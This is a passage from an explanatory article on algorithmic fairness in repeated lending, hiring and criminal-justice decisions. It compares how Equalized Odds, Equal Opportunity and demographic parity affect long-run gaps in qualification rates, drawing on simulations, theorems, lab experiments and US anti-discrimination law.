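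The theorem concerns Equal Opportunity and demographic parity, but in this setting it also covers Equalized Odds. If qualified people's features have the same distribution in both groups, a lender who uses cutoffs can equalize true positive rates only by setting the same cutoff for both. Since unqualified people's features also have the same distribution in both groups, that cutoff also equalizes false positive rates. The most profitable rule under Equal Opportunity is therefore also the most profitable under Equalized Odds.

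The outcome depends on how acceptance affects people. Zhang and colleagues call the benefit of acceptance the "leg-up" effect and the harm the "lack of motivation" effect. If the leg-up effect is stronger for both qualified and unqualified people in both groups, either constraint leaves a gap no larger than the gap without constraints. If the lack of motivation effect is stronger for all of them, either constraint leaves a gap at least as large. The disadvantaged group remains behind in both cases.

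An unconstrained lender, like Coate and Loury's employer, sets a stricter cutoff for the group with fewer qualified people. Switching to a common cutoff raises that group's acceptances and lowers the other group's. This narrows the gap if acceptance helps people and widens it if acceptance makes them complacent. Demographic parity moves the cutoffs further in the same direction, so its effect is usually stronger in both cases.

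The figures below are gaps at equilibrium, in percentage points. They come from Zhang and colleagues' simulations, except for the Equalized Odds column, which follows from the reasoning above.

| Example | No constraint | Equal Opportunity | Demographic parity | Equalized Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance weakens motivation | 18.5 | 21.1 | 28.0 | 21.1 |
| Acceptance weakens motivation | 38.6 | 41.5 | 43.4 | 41.5 |
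| Acceptance helps | 19.1 | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| Acceptance helps | 61.3 | 48.7 | 36.1 | 48.7 |
| Acceptance helps, same transitions, different features | 26.4 | 17.4 | 0.2 | 0 |

A common cutoff mostly had modest effects. The cutoff widened the gap by 0.3 to 2.9 points in the nine examples where acceptance weakened motivation. It narrowed the gap by 0.1 to 12.6 points, but never closed it, in the nine where acceptance helped. When groups have different transitions, the choice of constraint seems to matter less than the transitions.

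### Breaking an equality that already exists

A constraint can also create a gap where an unconstrained lender would leave none. Zhang and colleagues call it "natural equality" when the unconstrained policy leads both groups to the same qualification rate. They proved that Equal Opportunity and demographic parity preserve natural equality if the groups' features have the same distribution and destroy it otherwise.

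Equalized Odds can also destroy equality between the groups, as a calculation with the two sets of transitions above shows. Suppose the lender breaks even on an applicant with a 50% chance of being qualified. In the group with the better transitions, its evidence again gives a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2. In the other group, the lender can identify only one in six unqualified applicants, and it accepts everyone else. The extra acceptances exactly offset the worse transitions, so both groups can settle at a qualification rate of 0.467.

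Under Equalized Odds, if the groups are equal in size, the most profitable rule has a true positive rate of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 0.79 in both. The group with better transitions receives many more loans and its qualification rate rises to 0.69, while the other group's falls slightly to 0.44. The population as a whole is better qualified than before, but a gap of 0.25 has opened between the groups.

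Such a precise balance would be rare. Zhang and colleagues note that natural equality occurs only under specific parameters and that natural inequality is more common. Still, the example shows that unequal error rates may offset a disadvantage that arises elsewhere.

### Credit scores and reoffending

Zhang and colleagues tested the model with realistic features by using the 2003 credit scores. Their simulated population was 12% black, with an initial repayment rate of 0.34, and 88% white, with a rate of 0.76. The scores determined what the lender could observe, but Zhang and colleagues assumed the probabilities of being qualified in the next round. They set this probability at 0.1 for rejected unqualified people and 0.9 for accepted qualified people. For rejected qualified people and accepted unqualified people, they varied it between 0.1 and 0.9.

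When both groups had the same transitions, black borrowers remained the disadvantaged group. Demographic parity generally brought the two repayment rates together. Equal Opportunity could do so when qualified people who were rejected were likely to stay qualified. When they were unlikely to stay qualified, it made the gap worse as acceptance became more helpful to unqualified people. Exact Equalized Odds, which adds the requirement of equal false positive rates, would have closed the gap in all these cases. The initial gap of 0.42 would shrink by at least 20% per round, falling below 0.05 after ten rounds.

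Zhang and colleagues also ran the simulation with less favourable transitions for black borrowers, and the gap grew. The credit data can't show which version is closer to the truth.

A second simulation used 5,278 records from COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. "Qualified" here means that a person reoffends, so a lower qualification rate is better, and the positive decision is incarceration. The initial qualification rates were 52.3% for African-American defendants and 39.1% for white defendants. The simulation imposed no fairness constraint, and its purpose was to show how complicated long-run behaviour can become.

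The rates may never settle. If incarceration reduces reoffending, a high reoffending rate leads the court to incarcerate many people, which lowers the rate. The court then incarcerates fewer people, and the rate rises again. Zhang and colleagues found such cycles in 29% of the cases they tried with transitions of this kind and the standard rule. The figure rose to 36% with a lower bar for incarceration and fell to 12% with a higher one. They found no cycles when incarceration increased reoffending. The result for Equalized Odds with common transitions still holds when the rates cycle, because the gap shrinks whatever sequence of rules the court follows, so the two groups' rates would end up rising and falling together.

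Zhang and colleagues submitted a draft that assumed incarceration makes people less likely to reoffend. Two reviewers objected, citing studies that suggest the opposite. One added that courts use COMPAS to inform decisions about detention before trial, not prison sentences. The published version includes all four combinations of effects on people who would and wouldn't have reoffended. When incarceration reduced reoffending, a lower threshold for incarceration always led to less long-term reoffending. When incarceration increased reoffending, a higher threshold led to less long-term reoffending in 99% of cases.

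Zhang and colleagues could not rank the fairness constraints in general for the two mixed combinations, in which a positive decision helps one type of person and harms the other. In these cases, small changes in the features or transitions can reverse the ranking. This is a serious limitation for lending, where a loan may well help people who repay it and harm people who default.

### Changing the cutoffs or the transitions

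Because the constraints are unreliable, Zhang and colleagues proposed three other interventions. In one, the lender keeps the fairness constraint but gives up some immediate profit. If acceptance helps people, the lender can lower both groups' cutoffs while still meeting the constraint, and both groups' qualification rates will rise. If acceptance weakens motivation, the lender should raise the cutoffs instead.

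As one reviewer observed, this raises qualification levels but doesn't necessarily narrow the gap. In the example with different transitions, suppose the lender moves from error rates of 0.8 and 0.2 to a more generous 0.9 and 0.4 in both groups. The groups' qualification rates then settle at 0.58 and 0.32 instead of 0.47 and 0.24, so both rise, but the gap grows from 0.23 to 0.26.

Another option is to drop the constraint and use a separate policy for each group. By varying each group's cutoff from rejecting everyone to accepting everyone, the lender can bring the better-off group to any rate between 0.2 and 0.75, and the other group to any rate between 0.09 and 0.5. Zhang and colleagues proved that the lender can equalize the groups at any rate within both ranges, here between 0.2 and 0.5. If the ranges don't overlap, no choice of cutoffs can equalize the groups.

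To bring the worse-off group up to 0.467, the lender would have to accept at least 83% of its unqualified members, compared with 20% in the other group. This departure from Equalized Odds would have to be permanent, unlike the temporary adjustments in Raab and Liu's controller, because the gap would reopen as soon as the error rates matched. The lender could reach equality more cheaply by rejecting everyone in the better-off group, which would fall to 0.2, and lending slightly less to the other. The same reviewer warned that equality often comes from making everyone worse off, and that the theorem does not account for this harm. Another reviewer noted that group-specific cutoffs may also be illegal.

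The remaining proposal is to change the transitions by supporting people after they are accepted or rejected. Raising any of the four probabilities always raises a group's equilibrium rate. If unqualified members of the worse-off group who were rejected had a 0.1 chance of becoming qualified instead of 0.05, the group would settle at 0.32 instead of 0.24, without any change in the lender's decisions. If all four probabilities matched the other group's, Equalized Odds would close the gap. The reviewer objected that nobody controls these probabilities. That seems too strong, since training and advice can affect people's prospects. Zhang and colleagues cite research on group lending in which training and leadership improved repayment. But Equalized Odds alone does not oblige a lender to pay for this support.

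### Lending simulations with many rounds

The model above divides people into two types, so an unqualified person can catch up in one good round. Credit scores depend on a longer history. *Fairness Is Not Static*, a 2020 paper by D'Amour, Srinivasan and colleagues at Google, explores this by extending Liu and colleagues' one-round lending model to many rounds. Srinivasan (2020) describes the design and results in *ML-fairness-gym*.

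Two groups start with different distributions of credit scores. As in the one-round model, repaying a loan raises a borrower's score and defaulting lowers it. In each step, the simulation draws an applicant, and the bank lends to them if their score is above a cutoff. The bank learns from the loans it has made and sets its cutoffs to maximize profit, either alone or subject to Equal Opportunity.

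Over 100 steps, the bank that met Equal Opportunity sometimes used a lower cutoff for the disadvantaged group and lent to too many people who defaulted. The gap in credit scores became wider than under the profit-maximizing bank, but the disadvantaged group also received significantly more loans. Srinivasan therefore concludes that the constraint could be better or worse for this group, depending on whether welfare is measured by loans or credit scores. The result is unfavourable if long-term fairness means closing the qualification gap, though it doesn't show what Equalized Odds would have done.

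In the simulation, the bank equalized true positive rates at every step, yet the rates over the whole simulation were unequal. For example, suppose the bank accepts 90% of qualified applicants from each group in the first year and 50% in the second. One group has 100 qualified applicants in the first year and 50 in the second, while the other has 50 and then 100. Over both years, the bank accepts about 77% of qualified applicants from the first group and 63% from the second.

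| | Accepted in year 1 | Accepted in year 2 | True positive rate over both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group with more early applicants | 90 of 100 | 25 of 50 | 77% |
| Group with more late applicants | 45 of 50 | 50 of 100 | 63% |

This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each part of the data disappears in the total. The same can happen to false positive rates, so a lender who meets Equalized Odds every year may appear to violate it over a decade. An auditor's choice of period can therefore affect the result whenever the number of qualified applicants changes, as it must if a gap is closing.

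Later lending simulations have mostly tested the same two constraints. *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025) focuses on demographic parity and Equal Opportunity, and lists "equal odds" among the definitions that might give different results. In *The Backfire Effects of Fairness Constraints*, Sun, Cuesta-Infante and Veeramachaneni (2022) describe one of their policies as meeting "equalized odds constraints", but it equalizes only false positive rates, so it is neither Equalized Odds nor Equal Opportunity.

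In their results, the ranking of the policies depends on the measure. They applied each policy repeatedly to simulated borrowers and compared how far the two groups' chances of repayment had moved since the start. When repayment raised a score by 150 points and default lowered it by 75, the equal false positive rate policy produced the largest difference between the groups' average changes, 0.024, compared with 0.011 under no constraint and 0.005 under demographic parity. When they compared median changes instead, demographic parity produced the largest difference, 0.039, and the other two policies were below 0.01. When the penalty to borrowers for defaulting was larger, demographic parity also produced the largest difference in average changes.

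Readers cannot tell from these figures whether a gap closed. Sun and colleagues measure the absolute difference between the two groups' changes, so a disadvantaged group that catches up counts the same as one that falls behind. They call it a backfire when this measure is at least as large as it was at the start. The measure starts at zero by definition, so every policy meets that condition.

Applicants may also stop applying, which Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues simulated over five rounds of lending in *Long-term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*. Some left because the bank had twice rejected them although they would have repaid. Others left after a rejection if they saw their own group's applicants faring worse than the other group's. Each applicant could observe ten others, eight from their own group.

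After five rounds, long-term unfairness (zero is perfectly fair) was 0.244 with no constraint, 0.329 under Equal Opportunity and 0.610 under demographic parity. The unconstrained bank did better partly because disadvantaged applicants had left. After the first round of departures, the shares of the two groups still applying differed by 26.6 percentage points, compared with 4.2 under Equal Opportunity. When Dankloff and colleagues kept everyone in the simulation, the unconstrained bank's unfairness was higher. A gap among current applicants can thus shrink because disadvantaged people stop applying, even if no one's qualifications improve.

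The simulation's design also makes it hard for any constraint on error rates to narrow the gap. In every round, the features that determine repayment rise by 1.0 in one group and by only 0.2 in the protected group, whatever the bank decides. This is an extreme form of the unequal transitions in Zhang and colleagues' model, and equal true positive rates are unlikely to overcome it.

Palit and colleagues trained lenders to pursue either Equal Opportunity or equal wealth in a simulator that also lets applicants withdraw. The algorithm puts more weight on fairness while the lender violates its constraint and less once the lender meets it. Under Equal Opportunity, the lender met the constraint early and the weight fell. They found that the lender then behaved like one that pursued only profit. Between 15% and 26% of each group never received a loan, and women gradually stopped applying.

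This shows how a lender can satisfy a constraint on true positive rates while much of the population goes without credit. The experiments don't test whether the qualification gap closes, because each applicant's chance of default stays fixed throughout, even as repaid loans make borrowers wealthier.

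## The case for aiming at long-run outcomes directly

A lender who follows Equalized Odds controls its error rates but does not directly control the qualification gap between groups. In the models discussed so far, whether the gap closes depends on costs, transitions and starting points, none of which the lender can infer from its error rates. A decision maker who mainly wants to close the gap could instead choose decisions for their effect on it. Proposals for doing this differ mostly in how much the decision maker has to know about how people respond.

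### Why target the gap?

Closing the gap in qualification rates would also remove a well-known conflict between fairness criteria. Besides Equalized Odds and demographic parity, researchers often ask for sufficiency, which requires the same share of accepted people to be qualified in every group, and likewise for rejected people. Chouldechova and, separately, Kleinberg and colleagues proved that an imperfect decision rule can't meet both Equalized Odds and sufficiency when qualification rates differ between groups.

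In the first lending example, 14% of approved applicants in one group are unqualified, compared with 37% in the other. If the second group's qualification rate rose from 0.3 to 0.6, matching the first group's, both figures would be 14% and both acceptance rates would be 56%. The same lender would then satisfy all three criteria.

Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (2024) argue in *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning* that a decision maker whose rule changes people's behaviour can sometimes make groups equally qualified. They look for a single rule under which, once people have responded, the groups are equally qualified and the fairness criteria all hold. Most researchers had treated equal qualification rates as a lucky special case because they assumed a decision maker couldn't choose them.

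Tang and colleagues set a more demanding target, K-step Tier Balancing. It requires that after K rounds of decisions, a person's tier (the hidden socio-economic status in their model) is statistically independent of the person's group, so equal group averages are not enough. They look at hidden causes because measured features can mislead. For example, changing the income on someone's record does not change their ability to repay.

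There is a proof that, outside special cases, no decision rule can reach this target in one round. Suppose acceptance raises a tier by 20% and rejection lowers it by 20%, and take someone whose tier is 0.6 but would have been 0.3 in the other group. Even if a lender rejected everyone in this person's group and accepted everyone in the other, the two values would still differ after one round, at 0.48 and 0.36. A second round would overshoot, bringing them to 0.38 and 0.43. The theorem covers any one-round decision, so it applies to demographic parity as much as to Equalized Odds. But it concerns exact equality after a single round, so it has little bearing on a lender who has many rounds and can accept a small remaining gap.

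### Equal acceptance rates as a lever

The least demanding approach is to impose demographic parity in every round and rely on it to make the groups converge. Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2018), in *From Fair Decision Making To Social Equality*, worked out when this succeeds. The institution in their model knows nothing about how people respond and maximizes its immediate return in each round, subject to demographic parity.

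Mouzannar and colleagues model an institution that can identify qualified people perfectly. Without a demographic parity constraint, it accepts all of them and nobody else, which satisfies Equalized Odds. They don't discuss Equalized Odds, but their results in effect compare it with demographic parity.

Let q be a group's qualification rate. Its rate in the next round is

q × f₁ + (1 − q) × f₀,

where f₁ is the chance that a qualified person stays qualified and f₀ the chance that an unqualified person becomes qualified. Both chances depend on how many qualified and unqualified members of the group the institution accepts, and they respond in the same way in both groups. In Zhang and colleagues' model, a person's chances depend only on their own decision. Here they can also depend on what happens to the rest of the group, so there may be several equilibria, and where a group ends up can depend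 on where it starts.

Suppose 60% of the better-off group and 30% of the worse-off group are qualified. The institution can equalize acceptance rates in two ways. Under-acceptance rejects half of the qualified people in the better-off group, so 30% of each group is accepted. Over-acceptance accepts 60% of each group, including 30 unqualified people out of every 100 in the worse-off group. Which is more profitable depends on the groups' sizes and on how much a good acceptance earns and a bad one costs. If a bad acceptance costs four times what a good one earns, over-acceptance is more profitable only when the better-off group makes up more than 80% of the population.

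To see why the choice matters, suppose a group's next qualification rate is 3a² − 2a³, where a is the share of the group that the institution accepts. A group then improves when the institution accepts more than half of its members and declines when the institution accepts fewer than half.

| Policy | Rates after one round | Rates in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained (meets Equalized Odds) | 65% and 22% | 100% and 0% |
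| Under-acceptance | 22% and 22% | 0% and 0% |
| Over-acceptance | 65% and 65% | 100% and 100% |

Mouzannar and colleagues' general theorems follow the same pattern. Under-acceptance closes the gap from almost any starting point, provided that people who are qualified now are at least as likely to be qualified next time as people who aren't. But the institution's long-run return is then no higher than under the unconstrained policy, and it may be lower because the population may be less qualified. When over-acceptance closes the gap, the long-run return is at least as high as under the unconstrained policy. However, they found no general condition that guarantees over-acceptance will close the gap, and it can even keep open a gap that would have closed under the unconstrained policy.

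The gatekeeper model of Paaßen and colleagues has a fixed number of places, so this choice doesn't arise there. Demographic parity also closes the gap in that model.

### How equal hiring rates can weaken incentives

Over-acceptance is risky because it can reward people for not qualifying. Coate and Loury proved that affirmative action can leave employers correctly believing that one group is less productive, even when both groups start with the same abilities.

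The earlier example of a self-confirming stereotype shows how. The test there gives an unclear result to 60% of qualified workers and 20% of unqualified ones, and correctly passes or fails the rest. Suppose 80% of the majority and 40% of the minority are qualified, and the minority makes up a tenth of the workforce. The employer hires everyone in the majority who passes or gets an unclear result, which is 84% of that group. It must now hire 84% of the minority too. Lowering the majority's hiring rate instead would cost the employer more, because that group is so much larger.

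To reach 84%, the employer has to hire every qualified minority worker and 73% of the unqualified ones, including many who failed the test. Qualifying now raises a minority worker's chance of a job by only 27 percentage points, so with the same costs as before, only 27% qualify in the next round. The employer then has to hire even more people who failed. The minority's qualification rate drops to 22% and then settles at 20%, half of what it was before the policy. Under Equalized Odds, the employer would profit most by hiring everyone in both groups who passed or had an unclear result, and the minority's qualification rate would rise to 80% in one round.

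This is the best argument for equalizing error rates instead of acceptance rates when people respond to incentives. It isn't conclusive, because a different policy on acceptance rates might preserve the incentive. In *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*, Hu and Chen (2017) propose requiring firms to hire the same share of each group only when workers enter the labour market, through temporary jobs. Workers later move to a permanent market, where firms hire on individual records of good work and face no constraint.

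In their model, ability has the same distribution in both groups, but education costs more for members of a group with a poor reputation, one in which few members have recently done well in skilled jobs. To hire equal shares of both groups, firms set a lower education requirement for that group. The most able members of each group then invest just enough in education to be hired. Firms observe education exactly, so unlike the employer in the previous example, they never hire someone who hasn't invested. Workers also have to perform well to get a permanent job.

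The gap closes because equally able entrants differ less in performance than in qualifications. Suppose workers who make an effort do good work 90% of the time, while workers who make little effort do good work 60% of the time if qualified and 30% if not. If 40% of qualified entrants and 70% of unqualified ones make little effort, 78% of the qualified and 48% of the unqualified do good work. A 20-point gap between the groups in the share of qualified entrants therefore produces a 6-point gap in the share who do good work. A better reputation then makes education cheaper for the next generation.

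Hu and Chen proved that the groups converge to a single equilibrium with equal reputations, after which the hiring rule no longer changes anything. The proof assumes that a difference in reputation never produces a larger difference in the next generation's qualifications. In the example, the gap would still close unless the difference in qualifications were more than three times the difference in reputation, but the model does not establish how strong this effect is in a real labour market.

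They also proved that if firms would hire more skilled workers at the highest wage they can pay, the equal outcome leaves some people better off and nobody worse off than the unequal outcomes under unconstrained hiring. The rule keeps some members of the better-off group out of temporary jobs, but these workers would not have qualified for permanent ones. The comparison seems to leave out what they would have earned in the temporary jobs.

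### Choosing a rule by its equilibrium

Rateike, Valera and Forré (2024), in *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems*, propose choosing a decision rule by its long-run outcome. The decision maker first estimates how people in each group move between credit scores after each decision and outcome. It then searches for fixed rules whose equilibrium meets a chosen target and picks the one that does best on a further goal, such as profit.

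Suppose scores are either low or high, and the lender accepts everyone with a high score. In both groups, a fifth of high scorers fall to a low score each round. Low scorers rise with these probabilities:

| | Rejected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Second group | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The share of high scorers in a group stops changing when as many members rise to a high score as fall to a low one. If the lender accepts half of the low scorers in both groups, this share settles at 50% in the first group and 43% in the second. If the lender instead accepts three quarters of the low scorers in the second group, that group also settles at 50%. When repayment depends only on the score, equal shares of high scorers also mean equal qualification rates.

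Rateike and colleagues add a condition that guarantees each group will converge to a single equilibrium from any starting point. People must be able to move from any score to any other, and their returns to a score must not be limited to regular intervals. A one-off subsidy can't change this equilibrium, but a new decision rule or new transition probabilities can. A temporary measure has a permanent effect only if there is more than one equilibrium, as in Coate and Loury's model.

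They tested the method on the 2003 credit scores, divided into four categories, with assumed score changes. The rule had to maximize profit while keeping the groups' true positive rates within one percentage point of each other at equilibrium. This constraint is a long-run version of Equal Opportunity. Their framework can also target equal qualification rates, but this experiment doesn't test that. Under one fixed rule, the simulated population reached the target from different starting points. A lender that retrained every round to satisfy Equal Opportunity reached a similar level of fairness, but only by giving everyone a loan.

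These results depend on the estimated transition probabilities. In the two-score example, suppose low scorers in the second group who get a loan rise with probability 0.15, not 0.25. Accepting three quarters of them then leaves only 38% of the group with a high score, and the gap is larger than the one the lender expected under a common rule. A lender who is wrong about the direction of the effect does the most harm to the group it set out to help. If loans instead push these low scorers into debt and cut their chance of rising to 0.01, the share with a high score falls to 9%, compared with 13% if the lender had accepted half of them and 20% if it had accepted none.

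Rateike and colleagues measured the harm from such mistakes in a simulation based on the COMPAS reoffending records. They defined unfairness as the difference in true positive rates between groups and set a target of at most 0.01.

| What the decision maker knows | Unfairness at equilibrium | Total unfairness over 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| The true transitions | 0.009 | 3.3 |
| An estimate from past data | 0.070 | 13.0 |
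| Nothing at first, but it learns while deciding | 0.080 | 15.4 |
| An estimate from past data, which it keeps updating | 0.010 | 5.1 |

In this simulation, relying on past data alone left the difference in true positive rates about seven times as large as intended. A lender watching only its profits would not have noticed, because profit at equilibrium was almost the same as with full knowledge. Updating nearly removed the error and reduced total profit slightly.

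### Learning the response while making decisions

In *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics*, Yin, Raab and colleagues assume that the decision maker starts without a model of how the population responds to its decisions. They use reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm tries actions, observes what follows and adjusts. In their simulations, each action sets a cutoff for each of two groups. The algorithm maximizes its total return over a fixed number of rounds while keeping the total disparity below a limit. Disparity can be a difference in acceptance rates, error rates or qualification rates, so the limit can apply directly to the qualification gap.

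Yin and colleagues' first algorithm, L-UCBFair, learns over many episodes, each a full sequence of rounds. With high probability, its total shortfall in return relative to the best possible policy and its total disparity above the limit both grow no faster than the square root of the number of episodes. Four times as many episodes therefore halve the bound on the average shortfall. The proof of this guarantee assumes that the population's response is a linear function of some known summary of the population and the action. Yin and colleagues expect real populations to violate this assumption, so they also tested R-TD3, a more flexible algorithm that has no guarantee. R-TD3 gives disparity almost no weight in the first round and full weight in the last.

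In the simulations, people imitate successful members of their own group, as in Raab and Liu's model. When the task was to maximize true positives while limiting differences in acceptance rates, lenders that considered only the current round made the groups' qualification rates diverge, while both learning algorithms raised them to a high level in both groups. In one environment, accepting many people produced high returns at first but weakened the incentive to qualify, and L-UCBFair learned to forgo those early returns. When the target was equal qualification rates, both algorithms made the groups' rates converge.

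This is good evidence that an algorithm can find such policies in a simulator, but using one on real people raises further problems. Each episode in these experiments lasted 100 or 150 rounds and began with a new population, whereas a society can't start again after a failed attempt. Rateike and colleagues point out that feedback is also slow, since recidivism datasets usually follow people for two years and some loans last 30. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can truly validate the approach without deploying it on real populations, which they call "practically and ethically fraught". Raab and Liu's controller needs less exploration because it only reacts to the measured gap, but its designer still has to know whether a stricter cutoff helps or hurts the group that is behind.

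### What it costs the decision maker

Aiming directly at the gap between groups usually reduces profit at first. Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, define the price of fairness as the largest share of the maximum profit that can be lost by meeting a fairness requirement. They require the difference between two groups' average scores to stay below a limit after the decisions take effect.

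Over one round the price can be close to 100%, even when the groups are almost identical. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people differ only in that 10 members of the first have a score of 90 instead of 10. These 10 are the only people with whom the lender would make a profit, and the only ones whose scores a loan would raise. The average scores differ by 0.8 points, and lending to any of the 10 would widen the difference. If 0.8 is the limit, the lender can't make any profitable loans. (It could lower the first group's average by lending to people likely to default, but this would harm them and lose money.)

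Over many rounds, the lender can treat the cost as an investment. Jabbari and Wang's policy is to lend to people whose scores should rise as a result, even if the lender expects to lose money on some of them at first. In the lending example, scores rise on average if the chance of repaying is above two thirds, and the lender breaks even at 0.8, so the policy also accepts people between those two thresholds. As their scores improve, they become profitable customers. Nearly all of these borrowers eventually reach the maximum score, so the gap among them disappears.

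Jabbari and Wang proved that the price of fairness then becomes small, or zero if the lender can observe several outcomes before each change in a person's score. In their simulation of a million people over 100 rounds, the investment policy reduced the gap and earned more than every other policy tested, including one that maximized each round's profit.

The theorems need strong assumptions. If scores change after every loan, the people the lender invests in must succeed almost every time. In the lending example, borrowers with scores between two thirds and 0.8 default 20% to 33% of the time, so the theorem doesn't cover them. This version of the theorem also guarantees only that the gap shrinks. The simulation is somewhat reassuring, because the approach worked even though success rose more gradually with the score than the theorem requires.

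Two problems would remain even if the assumptions held. The lender would never lend to people whose scores a loan would probably lower, so a group with more such people can stay behind. The lender would also have to survive the early losses, and a competitor could attract the improved borrowers before the lender recovers those losses.

### Meeting Equalized Odds at the end

Somerstep and colleagues showed that a decision maker's ability to close the gap and then satisfy Equalized Odds depends on how many things the decision rule can reward. They first consider an employer who sees one noisy assessment of each worker, equally informative in both groups, and sets a cutoff for each group. Equalized Odds then requires the same cutoff for both. If one group starts with lower skills, or has more difficulty improving them, a common cutoff can't make the groups equally productive. More time would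 not help, because the calculation already includes everyone's long-run response.

The employer has more freedom if workers have many skills, only some of which they can improve. In Somerstep and colleagues' second model, a worker improves a skill by an amount equal to its weight in the hiring score divided by the cost of training. If training costs twice as much in one group, the employer can double the weights on trainable skills for that group, and both groups will improve equally. It can then equalize the error rates by adjusting the weights on the other skills, since those weights don't affect anyone's training. Somerstep and colleagues proved that with enough skills, many sets of weights make the groups equally productive while satisfying Equalized Odds, demographic parity and sufficiency.

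Equalized Odds and long-term fairness are therefore compatible in this model, but an employer can't find the weights that achieve both by checking error rates alone. It needs an accurate model of how workers respond. The theorem also assumes that the groups differ in either their starting skills or their training costs, but not both, although Somerstep and colleagues give a numerical example where both differ. The weights depend on group membership, so two workers with identical skills can have different chances of getting the job.

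### Unequal treatment and the law

Most of these proposals treat people differently by group for some time, and those who lose out may never benefit from the result. In the example above, under-acceptance turns away half of the qualified people in the better-off group. Hu and Chen concede that outcomes on the way to equality need not satisfy any notion of fairness. Equality can also take a long time to reach. In the two-score example, a gap of 30 percentage points shrinks to about two after five rounds, or 25 years if each round is a five-year loan. Mouzannar and colleagues mention the gap in American bachelor's degrees, which 13% of men and 8% of women held in 1967. Women had caught up by 2015.

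Defenders can reply that leaving the gap alone also harms people in every generation it lasts. Rateike and colleagues suggest combining a long-run policy with temporary help such as subsidies, which can make the transition fairer without changing the long-run outcome. Such help needs care, because the kind of shift in scores it produces made the transition less fair for one of their simulated populations.

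The law also limits group-specific rules. Jabbari and Wang assume that the decision maker may use group membership but note that this is sometimes prohibited. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex, with an exception for certain special-purpose credit programmes. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from using different cutoffs on employment tests by race or sex. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina.

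In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which tells federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. Under the disparate-impact doctrine, a neutral rule can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification. The order can't repeal a statute, and it leaves in place the bans on treating individuals differently by race or sex. Lenders and employers now have less reason to fear federal action over unequal outcomes, but group-specific cutoffs remain as legally risky as before.

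The same risk applies to Equalized Odds whenever meeting it requires separate cutoffs for each group, as it does with the usual post-processing method. Jabbari and Wang's investment policy avoids this risk because it applies one standard to everyone. But in Somerstep and colleagues' single-assessment model, no rule that ignores group membership can make the groups equally productive. In that model, an employer who must use a common cutoff could close the gap only by other means, such as helping to pay for training.

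## How people respond to acceptance and rejection

If a decision maker meets Equalized Odds exactly in every round, the response rule determines what happens to the qualification gap:

| Response rule | Effect on the gap | What we would expect to see in real groups |
|---|---|---|
| People invest when it pays, and costs are equal | Closes in one round | Past inequality stops mattering once incentives match |
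| Both groups have the same transition probabilities | Shrinks every round | An old gap fades steadily |
| People imitate members of their own group | The ratio of the groups' odds stays fixed | A gap lasts between groups that don't mix |
| Places are scarce, and a group's success helps its other members | Can grow | A small early lead becomes permanent |

Economists have studied how real people respond to acceptance and rejection, mostly to test theories of discrimination or evaluate affirmative action. None of these studies imposed Equalized Odds, so they can't show directly how it affects a gap between groups. But they help show which response rules are realistic.

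### Do people invest when it pays?

In a laboratory, an experimenter can give two groups identical costs and see whether a gap still appears. Fryer, Goeree and Holt (2005), in *Experience-Based Discrimination*, turned Coate and Loury's model into a classroom game. The game randomly assigns students to be employers, purple workers or green workers. Workers qualify by paying for training, and a test gives employers a noisy signal of whether a worker is qualified.

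Self-confirming stereotypes can develop in this game, but not reliably. *Discrimination in the Labor Market* (De Haan, Offerman and Sloof, 2011) reports that Fryer and colleagues found hardly any systematic discrimination. Outcomes with no difference between the colours are also common in classes, according to Veconlab's online introduction to the game, *Statistical Discrimination*.

De Haan and colleagues ran their own version with 144 students in Amsterdam over 50 rounds. Getting a job was worth 150 points, and workers drew a new training cost between 0 and 100 points each round. The test gave a good result to 75% of trained workers and 25% of untrained ones. In half the groups, each employer considered one worker at a time. In the other half, a green worker and a purple worker competed for each job.

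We can calculate the error rates from the published hiring figures and the test's accuracy, then apply the investment rule to predict how many workers should train. "Advantaged" means the colour whose workers employers hired more often after a good test result.

| | One applicant: disadvantaged | One applicant: advantaged | Two applicants: disadvantaged | Two applicants: advantaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
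| True positive rate | 77% | 81% | 40% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 39% | 45% | 14% | 23% |
| Incentive to qualify | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Predicted share who train | 58% | 54% | 38% | 55% |
| Actual share who trained | 71% | 74% | 51% | 59% |

Employers who considered one worker at a time came fairly close to Equalized Odds without being asked to, and workers of the two colours trained at similar rates, which fits the investment rule. But the two groups started out equal, so the result doesn't show that equal error rates would close an existing gap.

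With competition, employers favoured one colour, and workers of the other colour trained less. The investment rule predicts a gap of 17 percentage points, but the observed gap was 8.5.

The advantaged colour had almost the same incentive to train with and without competition, yet its training rate was 15 points lower with competition. A trained worker's chance of getting the job was also lower, at 60% instead of 81%. Workers may have paid more attention to that chance than to the difference that training made. If people generally do this, equal true positive rates matter more to them than equal false positive rates, and Equal Opportunity might motivate them nearly as well as Equalized Odds. The experiment had only six groups in each version, which is too few to settle the question.

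Competition also turned small leads into lasting ones, much as in the models with scarce places. In four of the six groups with competition, the colour that trained slightly less at the start was at a disadvantage by about round 10 and stayed there. This happened because many employers preferred the leading colour when both applicants had good results. Those employers violated Equalized Odds, so the experiment doesn't show a gap growing while Equalized Odds is met.

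The disadvantaged workers didn't give up training, contrary to the simplest theory. About 42% of employers didn't consistently favour either colour when both applicants had good results. The other employers still hired the disadvantaged worker 87% of the time when only that worker had a good result.

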